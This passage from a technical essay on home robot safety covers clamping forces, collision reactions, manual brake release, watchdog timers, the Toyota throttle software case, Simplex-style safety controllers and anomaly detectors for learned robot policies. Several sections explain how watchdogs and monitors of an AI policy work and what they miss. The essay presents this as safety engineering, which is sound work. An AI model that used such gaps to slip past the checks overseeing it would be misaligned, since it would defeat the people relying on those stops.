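This force keeps growing with the robot's mass, whereas the force on a free head levels off. *Requirements for Safe Robots* (Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger, 2009) calculated that an effective mass of 17 kg already produces 90 percent of the greatest possible force on a free head.

They put the stiffness of the upper jaw at about 100,000 newtons per metre and its breaking force at 660 newtons. With an effective mass of 4 kg, typical of the light research arm they tested, the formula gives about 630 newtons at 1 metre per second and 1,260 at 2. Their simulations of a trapped head gave almost the same results, 600 and 1,200 newtons, even though the simulated arm braked as hard as it could. A rigid 30 kg humanoid walking into a trapped jaw at 1.4 metres per second would exert about 2,400 newtons. A soft body like NEO's should reduce that force, but a robot may be dangerous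 beside a wall even if it is harmless in the middle of a room.

A slow squeeze can do the same damage. At that stiffness, the jaw breaks once the arm has pushed it in by 6.6 millimetres. An arm moving at 25 centimetres per second covers this distance in 26 milliseconds, while one moving at 5 centimetres per second takes 130 milliseconds. The slower arm has time to prevent the break if it detects the contact and reacts in a way that removes the force.

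NEO's low score on the Head Injury Criterion is weak evidence that its squeezing is safe, because the criterion is based on acceleration and a slowly squeezed head hardly accelerates. Yet Haddadin and colleagues cite a car workers' union report in which most robot injuries involved clamping.

Even a weak arm can squeeze hard when it is nearly straight. If an arm has two segments of length l, an elbow that exerts a torque τ and a bend of φ away from straight, it can push outwards along its length with a force of

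F = τ / (l sin(φ/2))

With 40 cm segments and 50 newton-metres at the elbow, the force is about 180 newtons when the elbow is bent 90 degrees from straight, 720 at 20 degrees and nearly 2,900 at 5 degrees. In the 2009 paper's analysis, a rigid arm without collision detection could break a trapped jaw anywhere in the last 27 centimetres before it was fully stretched. If the arm detected contact at 10 percent of its maximum torque and stopped instantly, this range shrank to about 2 centimetres. A home robot reaching for a high shelf often has its arm nearly straight, so if someone is standing between it and the shelf, it should probably step closer instead of stretching.

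### Freeze, go limp or retreat

Much of the work on how a robot should react to contact goes back to *Collision detection and safe reaction with the DLR-III lightweight manipulator arm* (De Luca, Albu-Schäffer and colleagues, 2006). The paper's software uses the robot's internal sensors to detect collisions. It calculates from a model of the arm how the arm should be moving under its motors and gravity, and attributes any difference from its actual motion to an outside force. It also estimates the force's direction, so the robot can move away without needing touch-sensitive skin.

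Two years later, Haddadin and colleagues compared several collision reactions on a 14 kg robot arm with a torque sensor in every joint. To make the collisions repeatable, they drove the robot at 0.4 metres per second into a spring-mounted sled that roughly imitated a human arm.

| Reaction | What the robot does | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| None | Continues along its path | It kept compressing the spring |
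| Freeze | Holds the position where it detected the contact | It moved about 10 to 12 mm, lost contact, and the sled bounced back into it |
| Go limp | Switches to gravity compensation | The force fell to zero within 0.4 seconds, after a mild second push |
| Flee | Moves away from the force | It withdrew fastest at first, but the sled bounced back and a weak force lingered |

None of the reactions reduced the first peak of force, which was over within 25 milliseconds. The researchers recommended that the arm first pull away quickly and then go limp.

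They also ran the arm into a person's chest at 0.7 metres per second. The arm detected the contact in about 14 milliseconds. Whether it then froze or went limp, the force stayed below about 75 newtons and ended within a tenth of a second. If the arm had not reacted, the force would have exceeded the 150 newtons that an industrial standard then allowed.

Freezing looks as good as going limp in this case because the person was free to move and the blow pushed them clear of the arm. Someone with a wall behind them can't move back. Suppose their chest pushes back with 10 newtons for every millimetre of compression, and the arm freezes 15 millimetres after first touching them. It then presses with 150 newtons until something moves it, and harder each time they breathe in. In *Robot Collisions*, Haddadin, De Luca and Albu-Schäffer (2017) also note that stopping is the simplest reaction but can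 leave the robot blocking or constraining the person.

The robot could also back up along the path it took. In the 2008 paper, the arm slows down when someone pushes against its motion, stops if they push harder, and then runs its planned movement backwards. This would suit a cluttered kitchen because the arm has just come through that space, whereas moving directly away from the push might drive an elbow into a cupboard or another person. However, the researchers designed the method for ordinary contact during a task and deliberately left it out of their collision comparison. Their demonstration shows that a person can push the arm back along its path, but not how quickly the method would release someone who was trapped.

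More recently, Mohammad, Schappler and colleagues (2023) tested clamping directly in *Safe Collision and Clamping Reaction for Parallel Robots During Human-Robot Collaboration*. They used a parallel robot, in which several jointed legs move one platform and can trap something between their links. In an ordinary collision, going limp ended the contact in 34 milliseconds, while retreating took 74 milliseconds. In a clamp, going limp did not end the contact, probably because the software didn't cancel small resisting forces in the motors. Retreating released the clamp, and so did opening the trapping joint while retreating, though more slowly.

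In tests of retreating and opening, at up to about 0.4 metres per second, the contact ended within 130 milliseconds and the force stayed at or below 70 newtons. That would be a good result for a home robot, but the tests used a laboratory machine that moves in one plane and has motors without gears to add friction. A geared arm might take longer to end the contact, or might not let go when it went limp.

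The robot also has to detect whether it has hit someone or clamped them. Mohammad and colleagues' neural network distinguished the two about 80 percent of the time in arm positions it hadn't seen in training. To limit harm when the network is wrong, the robot goes limp if the force rises to four times the level that triggered the reaction, on the assumption that its first response is making things worse. This is sensible after a collision, but their results suggest that it may leave a clamped person stuck. *SafePR* (2025) extends the approach by estimating which part of the robot is in contact, then choosing between retracting that part and opening the clamping joint, while avoiding collisions between the robot's own parts.

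The evidence supports having a home robot pull back a short distance and then go limp, at least if its hand is empty. A robot holding a knife or a full pot should move much more cautiously, because jerking its hand back may cut or scald someone who was only leaning on its elbow.

### Freeing a trapped person without power

If the arm has locked against someone, switching it back on may be the wrong way to free them, because the fault that stopped it could make it move again. Industrial arms can therefore be moved by hand.

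On a Universal Robots arm, each brake has a friction clutch that slips if someone pushes or pulls the arm hard enough. Universal Robots' *Movement Without Drive Power* reserves forcing the arm this way for urgent emergencies and servicing. The Franka arm comes with a tool that unlocks one joint at a time, but the part of the arm beyond that joint can fall as soon as the tool goes in. If someone's life is in danger, Franka Robotics tells people to press the emergency stop and force the arm away, even though this damages the joints. They can also unscrew the arm from its base.

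Many other arms have buttons or menus that release the brakes. The *Operating manual* for emergencies with ABB's industrial robots warns rescuers to make sure the arm's weight doesn't increase the pressure on a trapped person. Hyundai Robotics' *Movement without drive power* advises supporting the arm with something like a crane before releasing a joint. It also says that everyone who installs, uses or repairs the robot should train for this.

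Households don't have cranes or trained rescuers, and the trapped person may be alone with the unlocking tool out of reach behind the robot. A clutch that slips when pushed could let them free themselves, but it can't slip too easily because the brake also has to hold the load. NEO can carry 8 kg in one arm, which weighs 78 newtons, so a brake that holds this load must resist at least 78 newtons at the hand. To lift the loaded arm off their chest, a person would have to overcome both the brake and the load. This would take about 157 newtons, like lifting 16 kg while lying down, not counting the arm's own weight. A clutch that slips easily upwards but not downwards would halve the effort, but it wouldn't help someone pinned against a wall.

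A person should also be able to move the robot's base after it stops. Hello Robot's *Stretch 4 Safety Guide* gives the robot's weight as 85 pounds (39 kg) and recommends that at least two people lift it, but one person can roll it away after pressing its stop button. Wheels that lock when the power fails would prevent the robot from being rolled away.

### Lifting and carrying people

Patient hoists, which carers use to move someone in a sling between a bed and a chair, generally have a mechanical release for emergency lowering. If the battery or electronics fail, the hoist holds its position until the carer operates the release. The patient's weight then lowers the sling, and friction or a damper keeps the descent slow. Lowering a 70 kg person by 40 centimetres releases about 275 joules, slightly more than a 30 kg humanoid releases when it falls over. Over ten seconds, that is about 27 watts,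 which a small damper can absorb.

A care robot needs an equivalent, but it is harder to build into a pair of human-like arms. The arms may have a dozen or more joints between them, and the person may tip out sideways if a rescuer releases the joints one at a time. A simpler design would do all the lifting with a single vertical column. The arms could then lock in place while one release lowered them together, keeping the person level. The robot would also need a base that stays upright without power, which rules out most two-legged designs.

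Lowering a person only helps if there is something safe underneath. Over a bed, the robot could probably lower them automatically after a fault, but over a hard floor or the edge of a bath it might be better to hold them and call for help. Someone who lives alone should be able to reach the release while in the sling, and it should be stiff enough that they don't pull it by accident.

There is little agreed data on how hard a robot may safely press on a frail body. *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), ISO's safety standard for personal care robots, covers machines that carry people but excludes medical devices. It states that no complete, internationally recognised limits for pain or injury from impacts existed when it was published, and that later editions might add figures for children and elderly people.

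### Six moments in a household

The following table is inferred from the mechanisms described so far rather than from test results. It applies to a robot that can keep its balance or has a stable base.

| Moment | Worst instant response | Better safe state | What the robot must still sense or power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrying a hot pan | Going limp or opening the gripper | Pan on a clear, flat surface, or held level until someone takes it | Arm and gripper motors, the pan's tilt, and a view of the surface and anyone nearby |
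| Knife in hand | Dropping the knife or jerking the arm back | Blade still and pointing away from people, then laid down | A gripper that stays shut without power, joint angles, and where people are |
| Glass in hand | Gripping at full force or letting go | Grip held at its present force, then the glass set down | Grip force and a little motor power |
| Arm across a doorway | Locking every joint and wheel | Arm folded and doorway clear, or a robot that one person can push aside | A few seconds of arm power, or joints and wheels that move by hand |
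| Person half lifted | Going limp | Person lowered slowly onto a bed or chair | Brakes and a damper that work without power, and knowledge of what is underneath |
| Stove left on | Going into lockdown without telling anyone | Stove off, or a person warned | A record of the unfinished task, and a working arm, loudspeaker or connection to the stove |

A spring that closes the gripper firmly when the power fails is right for a knife, but it may shatter a glass. A gripper that locks in its current position suits both better, and a screw drive can do that without power.

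In the stove case, stopping the robot doesn't make the home safe, because a pan of oil may still overheat. If its main computer has failed, the robot may have no record of turning the stove on. A timer on the stove that cuts the heat is more dependable than anything the robot could do, because it works even if the robot has failed completely.

### Planning for a stop at every step

A robot can't reach most of the better states in the table unless it has prepared for them. It can put a pan down quickly only if there is a clear surface within reach, and it can lower a person only if a bed or chair is underneath. *Physical AI*, a survey of AI-controlled robots by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), points out that a failure may leave a robot unable to continue its original plan, so it needs a way to recover, end the task safely or get help.

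The planner should therefore choose tasks and routes that allow a safe stop at every step. Before each movement, it could check what the robot would do if the main computer froze, the gripper failed or the battery died, and whether the necessary surface, brake or person would be available. If the robot would have no acceptable way to stop, the planner should change the step. Sun and colleagues' monitor estimates whether a robot can be stopped safely at a given moment. A planner could apply a similar test to a whole task in advance, taking into account the load and the people nearby.

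If the sink is two metres from the stove across an open floor, a robot moving at 1.4 metres per second carries the boiling water for about 1.4 seconds, mostly with nowhere to put it down. If it follows the worktop instead, it can keep the pot within half a metre of a surface all the way. It could also let the water cool first or ask an adult to carry the pot. When helping someone out of bed, it could lift them just clear of the mattress while a carer rolls the chair under them, so that they are never far above something soft.

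Such plans are slower, and some tasks have no safe version. A robot carrying a person down a staircase has nowhere to put them for most of the way, so it probably shouldn't attempt the task. A plan can also go out of date, for instance if someone puts shopping on the worktop where the robot planned to put the pot. The robot should check that spot before it picks up the pot and keep checking on the way. Other precautions take almost no effort. For example, the robot can turn off the stove before it lifts the pot, so that no burner is left on if it has to stop halfway to the sink.

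## How does a watchdog work, and what can it miss?

A frozen computer can't signal that it has frozen, so something outside it has to detect the failure. This is usually a watchdog, a timer that triggers a safe stop unless it keeps receiving a regular signal, called a heartbeat, from the system it monitors.

### From a simple timer to a test

The simplest watchdog counts down from a fixed time, say 30 milliseconds, and every heartbeat resets the count. If the computer crashes or gets stuck, the heartbeats stop and the count reaches zero. In most electronics, the watchdog then restarts the computer. A robot's watchdog must also stop the motors, which may otherwise keep carrying out their last command while the computer reboots.

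This timer accepts any heartbeat that arrives before the count reaches zero, however early. Analog Devices' *Why would a customer require a windowed watchdog part* describes a processor stuck in a loop that sends heartbeats continuously. The timer never runs out, although the processor is doing nothing useful.

A windowed watchdog also rejects heartbeats that come too early. If the software should finish a cycle every 10 milliseconds, the watchdog might accept only heartbeats that arrive 8 to 12 milliseconds after the previous one. This catches the runaway loop, and often a program that skips half its work and finishes early. *Implementing Robust Watchdog Timers for Embedded Systems*, from In Compliance Magazine, describes a counter that adds up badly timed heartbeats and clears once the timing recovers, so repeated lateness triggers a restart but one slow cycle doesn't. A longer, final time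 limit catches a computer that has stopped sending heartbeats.

Good timing doesn't prove that the computer still calculates correctly. A question-and-answer watchdog tests this by sending the computer a number and checking its reply, which should be the result of a small calculation on that number. In one such chip, described in Analog Devices' *Improving Industrial Functional Safety Compliance with High Performance Supervisory Circuits*, the number has eight binary digits. The computer drops the leftmost digit, shifts the rest one place to the left and adds a new digit on the right. The new digit is 1 if an odd number of the original fourth, fifth, sixth and eighth digits from the right were 1s, and 0 otherwise. For 10110010, three of those four digits are 1s, so the answer is 01100101. The sequence runs through all 255 nonzero values before it repeats, so a computer stuck on one answer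 would be right only once in 255 turns.

Texas Instruments' *TCAN1465-Q1, TCAN1469-Q1* (2024) describes a stricter watchdog that requires a four-part answer, with each part in the right order and at the right time. Texas Instruments' *Watchdog Sequence Events and Status Updates* describes a similar design in which correct answers at the wrong time still count as a failure.

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics in general, rates each method by how many faults it can detect. According to Analog Devices, a simple timer with its own clock is rated low and a windowed timer is rated medium. A high rating requires checking that the parts of the program ran in the right order as well as on time. For this check, each part can leave a marker when it runs, and the program sends its heartbeat only if all the markers are correct. These ratings are upper limits, and a maker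 can confirm what its own design detects only by deliberately introducing faults.

### A heartbeat for each process

A home robot's main computer runs several programs at once. Perception interprets the camera images, planning chooses the next movement, and motor control turns that movement into commands for the joints. A single heartbeat signal to the watchdog may show only that one of these programs is running. If perception crashes while motor control continues, a robot carrying a pot keeps moving through the kitchen using camera data that is several seconds old.

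Each process therefore needs its own heartbeat. A supervisor on the safety controller could work like this:

```
every 1 ms:
    for each process in (perception, planning, motor control):
        if its heartbeat carries a new cycle number:
            last_seen[process] = now

    if now - last_seen[motor control] > 30 ms:
        stop the motors directly
    else if now - last_seen[perception] > 100 ms
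         or now - last_seen[planning] > 300 ms:
        tell motor control to halt and hold still

    answer the hardware watchdog's question
```

The time limits differ because the processes run at different speeds. Each limit allows about three missed cycles if motor control runs 100 times a second, perception 30 times and planning 10 times. The cycle number goes up whenever a process completes a cycle, so the watchdog doesn't count a repeated old message as a heartbeat.

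The response also depends on which process has failed. If perception or planning stops signaling, motor control can still halt the arm and hold the pot level. If motor control stops signaling, the safety controller must stop the arm without it, for example by applying the brakes. On a two-legged robot, the safety controller would then need its own balancing program.

The last line of the code protects against a failure of the supervisor itself. If the supervisor freezes, it stops responding to a separate watchdog chip, which then triggers the stop. *In Compliance Magazine* describes similar layers of protection for multicore processors. Each core has a watchdog that can restart that core without restarting the others, and a master watchdog on another chip takes over if the restart fails.

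### How far the arm travels

Even a watchdog that works perfectly takes time to act. Suppose an arm is moving at 1 metre per second when motor control freezes just after sending a heartbeat. Heartbeats are due every 10 milliseconds and the watchdog acts after three misses, so 30 milliseconds pass before it triggers. The switch from the main computer to the brakes takes another 20 milliseconds, and the arm then slows at 5 m/s². If v is its speed, t the total delay and a the braking rate, the distance it travels is

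d = vt + v²/(2a)

The arm moves 5 centimetres during the 50-millisecond delay and another 10 while braking, for a total of 15. That is enough to hit a hand beside the pot, so the robot has to keep its distance from people even with a watchdog.

This calculation assumes that the arm holds its speed until the brakes act. If the fault makes the motors accelerate the arm at 10 m/s², it reaches 1.5 m/s during the delay and travels 29 centimetres in total. Slowing the arm reduces the distance more than a faster watchdog would. Without the runaway acceleration, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 5 centimetres in total, while the faster arm would still travel 12 centimetres even if the watchdog detected the freeze instantly.

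A longer timeout adds distance but prevents false stops, meaning stops when nothing dangerous was happening. Suppose that one heartbeat in 1,000 goes missing by chance, independently of the others, on a computer that is otherwise fine:

| Misses before a stop | Distance travelled | Time between false stops |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 cm | 10 seconds |
| 2 | 14 cm | 2.8 hours |
| 3 | 15 cm | 4 months |
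| 4 | 16 cm | 300 years |

Missed heartbeats tend to come in groups, so allowing a fourth miss may help less than these figures suggest. If the computer pauses for 50 milliseconds once a day while it loads a large file, a watchdog set to 30 or 40 milliseconds will stop the robot every day. A 60-millisecond timeout would prevent this, but the robot could travel 3 centimetres further before the watchdog stopped it than with the 30-millisecond setting. The maker therefore needs to know the longest harmless pause as well as the average rate of missed heartbeats. Running motor control on its own processor, where loading a file can't delay it, may be better still.

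### Its own clock, power and route to the motors

A watchdog may fail together with the computer if they share parts. If both use the same clock and it stops, the watchdog stops counting and never triggers. A clock that runs at half speed is harder to detect. Heartbeats then come every 20 milliseconds instead of every 10, but the 30-millisecond timeout also doubles to 60, so the watchdog detects no delay. If the computer then freezes, the arm can travel an extra 3 centimetres before the watchdog triggers.

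A shared power supply causes a similar problem, because one dip in voltage can disable both the watchdog and the processor it monitors. In Compliance Magazine recommends a separate clock, a dependable supply and a separate chip for the watchdog. The circuit should also stop the robot by default. For example, a switch that needs a steady signal to stay closed will open if the watchdog loses power.

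The watchdog also needs its own route to the motors, because a frozen computer can't pass on a stop command. The magazine describes a watchdog with two outputs, one that resets the processor after perhaps 100 milliseconds and one that cuts power or communications after 500. Half a second would be too long for the arm in the example, which would travel 62 centimetres. But two outputs suit a category 1 stop. The arm needs only 0.2 seconds to brake from 1 metre per second, so one output could start the controlled halt at once and the other could cut the power a quarter of a second later, even if the halt had failed.

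### The task that died in a Toyota

The best-known case of a badly designed watchdog comes from *Bookout v. Toyota*, a 2013 Oklahoma trial in which the plaintiffs blamed a crash on the electronic throttle of a 2005 Camry. Software experts Michael Barr and Philip Koopman testified for the plaintiffs. Koopman's slides (2014) describe skid marks 150 feet long, a sign that the driver was braking against an open throttle.

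Barr's team spent about 18 months studying Toyota's software. Barr's *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis* explains that the engine computer ran 24 programs, or tasks, all of which should have kept running. One, which the public documents call Task X, turned the accelerator pedal's position into a throttle command. Another task read the command and moved the throttle. If Task X stopped running, the throttle could stay at its last setting, and the pedal would no longer have any effect.

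The computer's watchdog got its heartbeat from a routine that the processor's timer ran at regular intervals, and that routine kept running after a task had died. In Barr's table of what happened when each of the 24 tasks died, the watchdog caught one death. Other mechanisms responded to eight, some only after the driver moved a pedal, and 15 escaped detection in at least one vehicle test. In one test, the car's cruise control was set to 68 miles per hour when a task died. The car accelerated past 90, and no safety mechanism intervened for about 30 seconds.

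Toyota had put all five backup modes inside Task X, so they stopped working when it did. A separate monitoring chip could respond when the driver changed the pressure on the brake. But if the driver was already braking when Task X stopped, the chip acted only after the driver took their foot completely off the brake, which few people would do in a car that was speeding up.

Barr concluded that the death of Task X had more likely than not caused the crash, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013). He couldn't identify the exact defect with certainty, partly because restarting the car erased the evidence. NASA engineers had examined the software earlier and found no specific defect, but they hadn't ruled one out, as Barr noted in a statement published in Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013). The cause of this crash is therefore less certain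 than the weakness of the watchdog, which the vehicle tests showed directly.

Each process in a robot should send its heartbeat only after completing its own work, and its backup must run somewhere else. The robot should also record why it stopped. *In Compliance Magazine* describes watchdogs that preserve the cause of a restart so that the computer can log it when it comes back on.

Barr also suggested a check that didn't depend on heartbeats. The monitoring chip could have restarted the engine computer whenever the driver was braking and the throttle wasn't closing. He estimated that this would have added nothing to the cost of each car, since the chip already had the signals and memory it needed. A robot's safety controller could likewise compare commands with results, and apply the brakes if an arm keeps moving after an order to stand still. But restarting the computer is safer in a car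 than in a walking robot. Barr described the effect on a moving car as a brief dip in engine speed, whereas a robot that loses its balancing software for a second may fall.

### What a safety controller and a second channel add

A watchdog chip can check only timing and simple answers. A safety controller can also read joint speeds, enforce limits on them, respond to the emergency stop button and choose between kinds of stop. Each extra function adds software that could fail, so designers keep the controller simple.

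Two-channel wiring keeps one broken part from disabling the stop. The controller sends the stop command along two separate lines to two power switches in a row, so if one switch sticks, the other can still cut the power. The controller can also detect the mismatch and block a restart until someone repairs the fault. Without that check, a stuck switch could go unnoticed for years, until the other one failed too.

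If each channel has a one in 1,000 chance of having failed when the robot needs it, and the failures are independent, both will have failed one time in a million. If one failure in twenty has a cause that disables both channels, such as boiling water in the electronics, that chance rises to about one in 20,000. A second channel therefore adds much less protection if it runs through the same damp compartment as the first.

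Two channels make it more certain that the power will go off, which is what an arm with good brakes needs, but they don't help a two-legged robot stay standing. To keep it upright, the designer would have to duplicate sensors, balancing software and perhaps motors, which would cost much more.

### How Agility changed its robots

Agility Robotics says that by the third generation, its Digit humanoid's only dedicated safety function was a remote emergency stop, so a person had to recognise the danger and press the button in time.

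The company then added a safety controller outside the robot, and Digit would fall if it lost contact with the controller. The account doesn't explain the mechanism, but presumably a lost signal counted as a fault and shut off the robot's power, as it should in a factory machine.

Agility next put the safety controller on board, using a programmable logic controller, a dedicated industrial computer. It could intervene if the main system had a software bug or made a bad decision. The company also added category 1 stops, so that Digit could come to a controlled halt before its power went off or if communication failed. In an announcement, Agility Robotics rated the controller's safety functions at performance level d, the second-highest of five reliability grades for machine controls. Customers' staff also got a handheld control so they could intervene themselves.

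With the controller on board, a stop no longer depends on an outside link. But a category 1 stop still ends with the power off, so a standing Digit could fall. Agility concluded that these measures weren't enough to guarantee the safety of people nearby, and it kept every deployed Digit behind barriers. The robots had operated for more than 65,000 hours by September 2026, according to Claims Journal, but hours spent behind barriers are weak evidence of how well a stop protects someone within reach.

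*Agility Robotics lifts the cage* (techAU) reports that Digit 5, which Agility designed to work without barriers, has a separate safety controller that makes the robot stop and sit when people are near. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that the company has also brought in FORT Robotics, a supplier of independent safety systems. FORT's contribution includes a pendant that lets a manager stop a robot instantly, and systems that use information from beyond the robot's own sensors.

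All of this is for workplaces. Agility Robotics expects a home robot to need far more advanced safety technology and much more evidence that it works. A parent is also unlikely to carry a stop pendant all day.

### Letting a simple controller take over

An onboard safety controller doesn't have to wait for the main computer to fail before taking over. In the Simplex architecture, a capable but unproven controller runs the machine while a simple, tested one stands by, and a decision module switches to the simple one before the machine reaches an unsafe state. The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the idea in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) describes it as combining two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

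For example, a robot arm might have to stay behind a line because a child is sitting on the other side. A learned policy moves the arm, and a simple controller can only brake it, at 5 m/s². The decision module checks the arm every 10 milliseconds, and switching to the simple controller takes another 20, so the module must allow for the policy accelerating the arm towards the line at up to 10 m/s² for 30 milliseconds. In that time, an arm moving at 1 m/s could travel 3.5 centimetres and reach 1.3 m/s, and it would then need another 17 centimetres to stop. The module therefore lets the policy keep control only while the line is more than about 20 centimetres away. For an arm moving at 0.5 m/s, the distance is about 8 centimetres.

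The arm stops short of the line whatever mistake the policy makes, so nobody has to understand or verify the neural network. The guarantee depends only on the position sensor, the brakes, the decision module and the assumed limit on acceleration, all of which engineers can test.

Two parts of this are difficult in a home. The first is locating the safety boundary, because a child, unlike a worktop, moves around, and finding a child in a camera image usually takes another neural network. The second is the simple controller, which for a legged robot has to bring the whole body to a balanced stop and is hard to prove safe in advance. The stoppability monitor of Sun and colleagues is a kind of decision module for this problem, but it relies on a learned estimate instead of a proof.

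*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace the advance proof that the backup controller is safe. For example, a robot could calculate a specific stopping movement before each new command and check it for collisions and falls. If the movement passed, the robot would keep it ready and carry out the command. Otherwise, it would use the last stopping movement that had passed. The robot would always need a checked stopping movement, but its backup controller wouldn't have to work from every possible position. The check still needs an accurate model of the robot and the room, and a loose rug or a running dog could make that model wrong.

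Checks that run outside the AI can still miss danger. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a separate supervising layer in 1,000 simulated trials. It intercepted 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions. When conditions changed during an action, it reduced how often the action continued unsafely from 100 to 22.2 percent of cases. That is a large improvement, but at that rate a household robot would still continue unsafely in more than a fifth of such cases.

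### NVIDIA's safety island

Halos for Robotics, a safety platform from the chip company NVIDIA, puts a powerful AI computer and a much simpler safety processor on one module. The safety processor, which NVIDIA calls a safety island, has its own power, clocks and connections, and is physically isolated from the main processors. In one design, it runs a finite state machine, a program with a small set of conditions and fixed rules for moving between them. It can trigger a stop or change the robot's speed, while neural networks elsewhere on the platform do the harder work of finding people in camera images.

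This resembles Simplex, except that the simple part depends on information from the complicated part. If the networks miss a person, the state machine can follow its rules correctly and still let the robot continue. NVIDIA's design therefore includes a monitor that checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike those the networks handle reliably. It also discards detections that arrive too late.

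NVIDIA gives the example of an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. The forklift's own sensors often wrongly register the cargo and trailer walls as obstacles, so the forklift moves very slowly or stops. Cameras in the building check the loading area, and if nobody is there, the state machine temporarily switches off the forklift's onboard protection. It switches the protection back on when a worker enters or the monitor finds a problem with the cameras.

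This saves time in a warehouse, where a company can mount cameras and control who comes in. It would be a poor model for a home, because if the cameras missed a toddler, the robot could be left without its onboard protection. A household system should use outside cameras only to trigger additional stops. Agility is using NVIDIA's module and operating software on board Digit 5 to detect people. This avoids the need for cameras in every room, but detection still depends on neural networks.

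### On time but wrong

A watchdog can detect missing or mistimed heartbeats, and a question-and-answer watchdog can also detect faulty arithmetic. A learned policy can have none of these faults and still choose a dangerous movement. For example, a policy that mistakes a toddler's hand for a dishcloth can close the gripper on it while sending every heartbeat on time. Many neural networks do the same amount of calculation for every image, so they produce wrong answers as quickly as right ones. If steam covers the camera lens, the perception system can still deliver 30 results a second. The question-and-answer test doesn't catch these errors either, because a processor running a badly trained network still does its arithmetic correctly.

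## How can a robot tell that its own AI is going wrong?

A robot needs checks on its learned policy's decisions as well as on its timing. Some of these checks are physical limits, such as a speed cap, that apply whatever the policy decides. Others are anomaly detectors, software that flags situations or behaviour unlike what the robot handles reliably. Nearly all the evidence on these detectors comes from laboratory arms, simulation and drones, so how well the detectors work in homes is mostly a guess.

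### What goes wrong while the computer runs normally

Many recent policies are vision-language-action models. To make one, developers take a vision-language model, a network that answers questions about images in text, and train it further to output movements. *SAFE* (2025) reports that these policies succeed 80 to 90 percent of the time on tasks from their training, but only 30 to 60 percent of the time on new tasks.

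An unfamiliar scene can cause a robot's AI to go wrong. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* that a scene can be unfamiliar even within the conditions a system was designed for. A road-sign detector may fail on a rare sign because few training images contained it, or on a common one because the network never learned it properly. A home robot could likewise fail to detect an oxygen tube lying across a bedroom floor. Dim light or a dirty lens can also make a familiar room look different from the training images.

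A policy can also misread an object it sees clearly. *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models* gives the example of Tesla cars that braked for pictures of stop signs on billboards. No component had failed, but the system lacked the common sense to ignore a picture. A robot might similarly try to pick up a cup printed on a tablecloth.

A robot's AI may also misunderstand an instruction. A robot told to clear the table could throw away the pills that someone had laid out for the evening. Its movements would be smooth and the table would look tidy, so neither would reveal the mistake.

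Other failures are visible in the robot's movement. It may drift away from the target, freeze, or repeat a failed grasp indefinitely. But the movement often doesn't reveal the cause. Gao and colleagues note that a gripper may miss a cup because the position estimate was out of date, the grasp was unsuitable, or the arm moved too late. A detector may therefore correctly detect a failure without indicating how to fix it.

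### Limits that need no AI

A safety controller can cap the speed of each joint and the arm's force and range of movement without information about the policy's goal. It can also keep the hand out of fixed zones, such as the space above a lit stove. These limits need only joint sensors, a map and simple arithmetic.

In *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots*, Zhong, Liu and Wang (2026) keep physical limits outside the AI's control. Their system generates 8 or 16 possible movements, and a learned model ranks them by predicted progress and risk. A separate program then removes every movement that breaks a physical limit, so the model can only influence the choice among permitted movements. If none remain, the robot makes a safe stop.

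The guarantee covers only hazards the program can measure. Zhong and colleagues exclude sensor blind spots and loads missing from the robot's model, both of which are common in homes.

A force limit that lets the robot do useful work can also be too high to protect a child. If two fingers hold a 2 kg pot by friction alone, with a friction coefficient of 0.3, each finger has to press with about 33 newtons. The maker can't set the gripper's limit below that for a robot that carries such pots, yet 33 newtons may well hurt a toddler's hand. The robot could use a lower limit for dishcloths, but that wouldn't help if it mistook the child's hand for a pot handle. The child's safety would then depend on the AI again, which is why anomaly detectors are worth having.

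### Unfamiliar input

The most direct kind of anomaly detector measures how far the current situation is from the training data. Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-FAIL*, do this with the numbers in the last internal layer of the policy, just before it outputs a movement. They record the average of these numbers over the training data and how the numbers vary together. While the robot works, they calculate

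d² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

where f is the current list of numbers, μ is the average list and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes the normal variation. This is the squared Mahalanobis distance. With only one number, it is the squared count of standard deviations from the average. If the average is 10 and the standard deviation is 2, a reading of 16 gives d² = 9.

Together with a second detector, the method added only 1 to 3 milliseconds to policies that take 77 and 136 milliseconds to plan a movement. It also needs no examples of failure.

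However, the distance may also rise when the robot is working well, for example when it clears a table with a new tablecloth. In the simulations in *SAFE*, a distance of this type scored a failed run higher than a successful one about 80 percent of the time on familiar tasks and 67 percent on new ones, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In a home, I worry more about the opposite error, where something dangerous looks familiar. If the policy mistakes the toddler's hand for a dishcloth early in its processing, the last layer may look the same as when the robot picks up a real dishcloth.

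### Disagreement between plans

Most of these policies plan a short sequence of movements, carry out the first part and then plan again. Many are also partly random, so the same camera image can produce several different plans. If the plans differ widely, the policy may not have a reliable way to continue.

A detector can measure this by having the policy generate many plans at once, but that takes time. In *SAFE*, generating ten plans instead of one slowed two policies by factors of 1.5 and 2.2, and the original tests of one such detector used 256 plans. Robots with large policies can't generate that many quickly enough while they are moving.

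A method that needs less computation compares each new plan with the unused part of the previous one. Suppose the old plan put the hand 30 centimetres left of the sink in half a second, and the new plan puts it 10 centimetres to the right. One such change may be a sensible correction, but repeated changes suggest that the policy is failing. Seligmann and colleagues divide the mismatch by the speed of the planned movement, because a given error matters more in slow, precise work. *ActProbe* (2026) combines a similar comparison with the overall size of the planned movements, and also needs only one plan at a time.

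Checking whether a robot's plans stay consistent detects jerky behaviour well but is poor at detecting confident mistakes, because a robot that smoothly carries a pot to the wrong place has consistent plans throughout. Plans can also disagree harmlessly, for instance when the robot can pass a vase equally well on either side.

### The policy's internal activations

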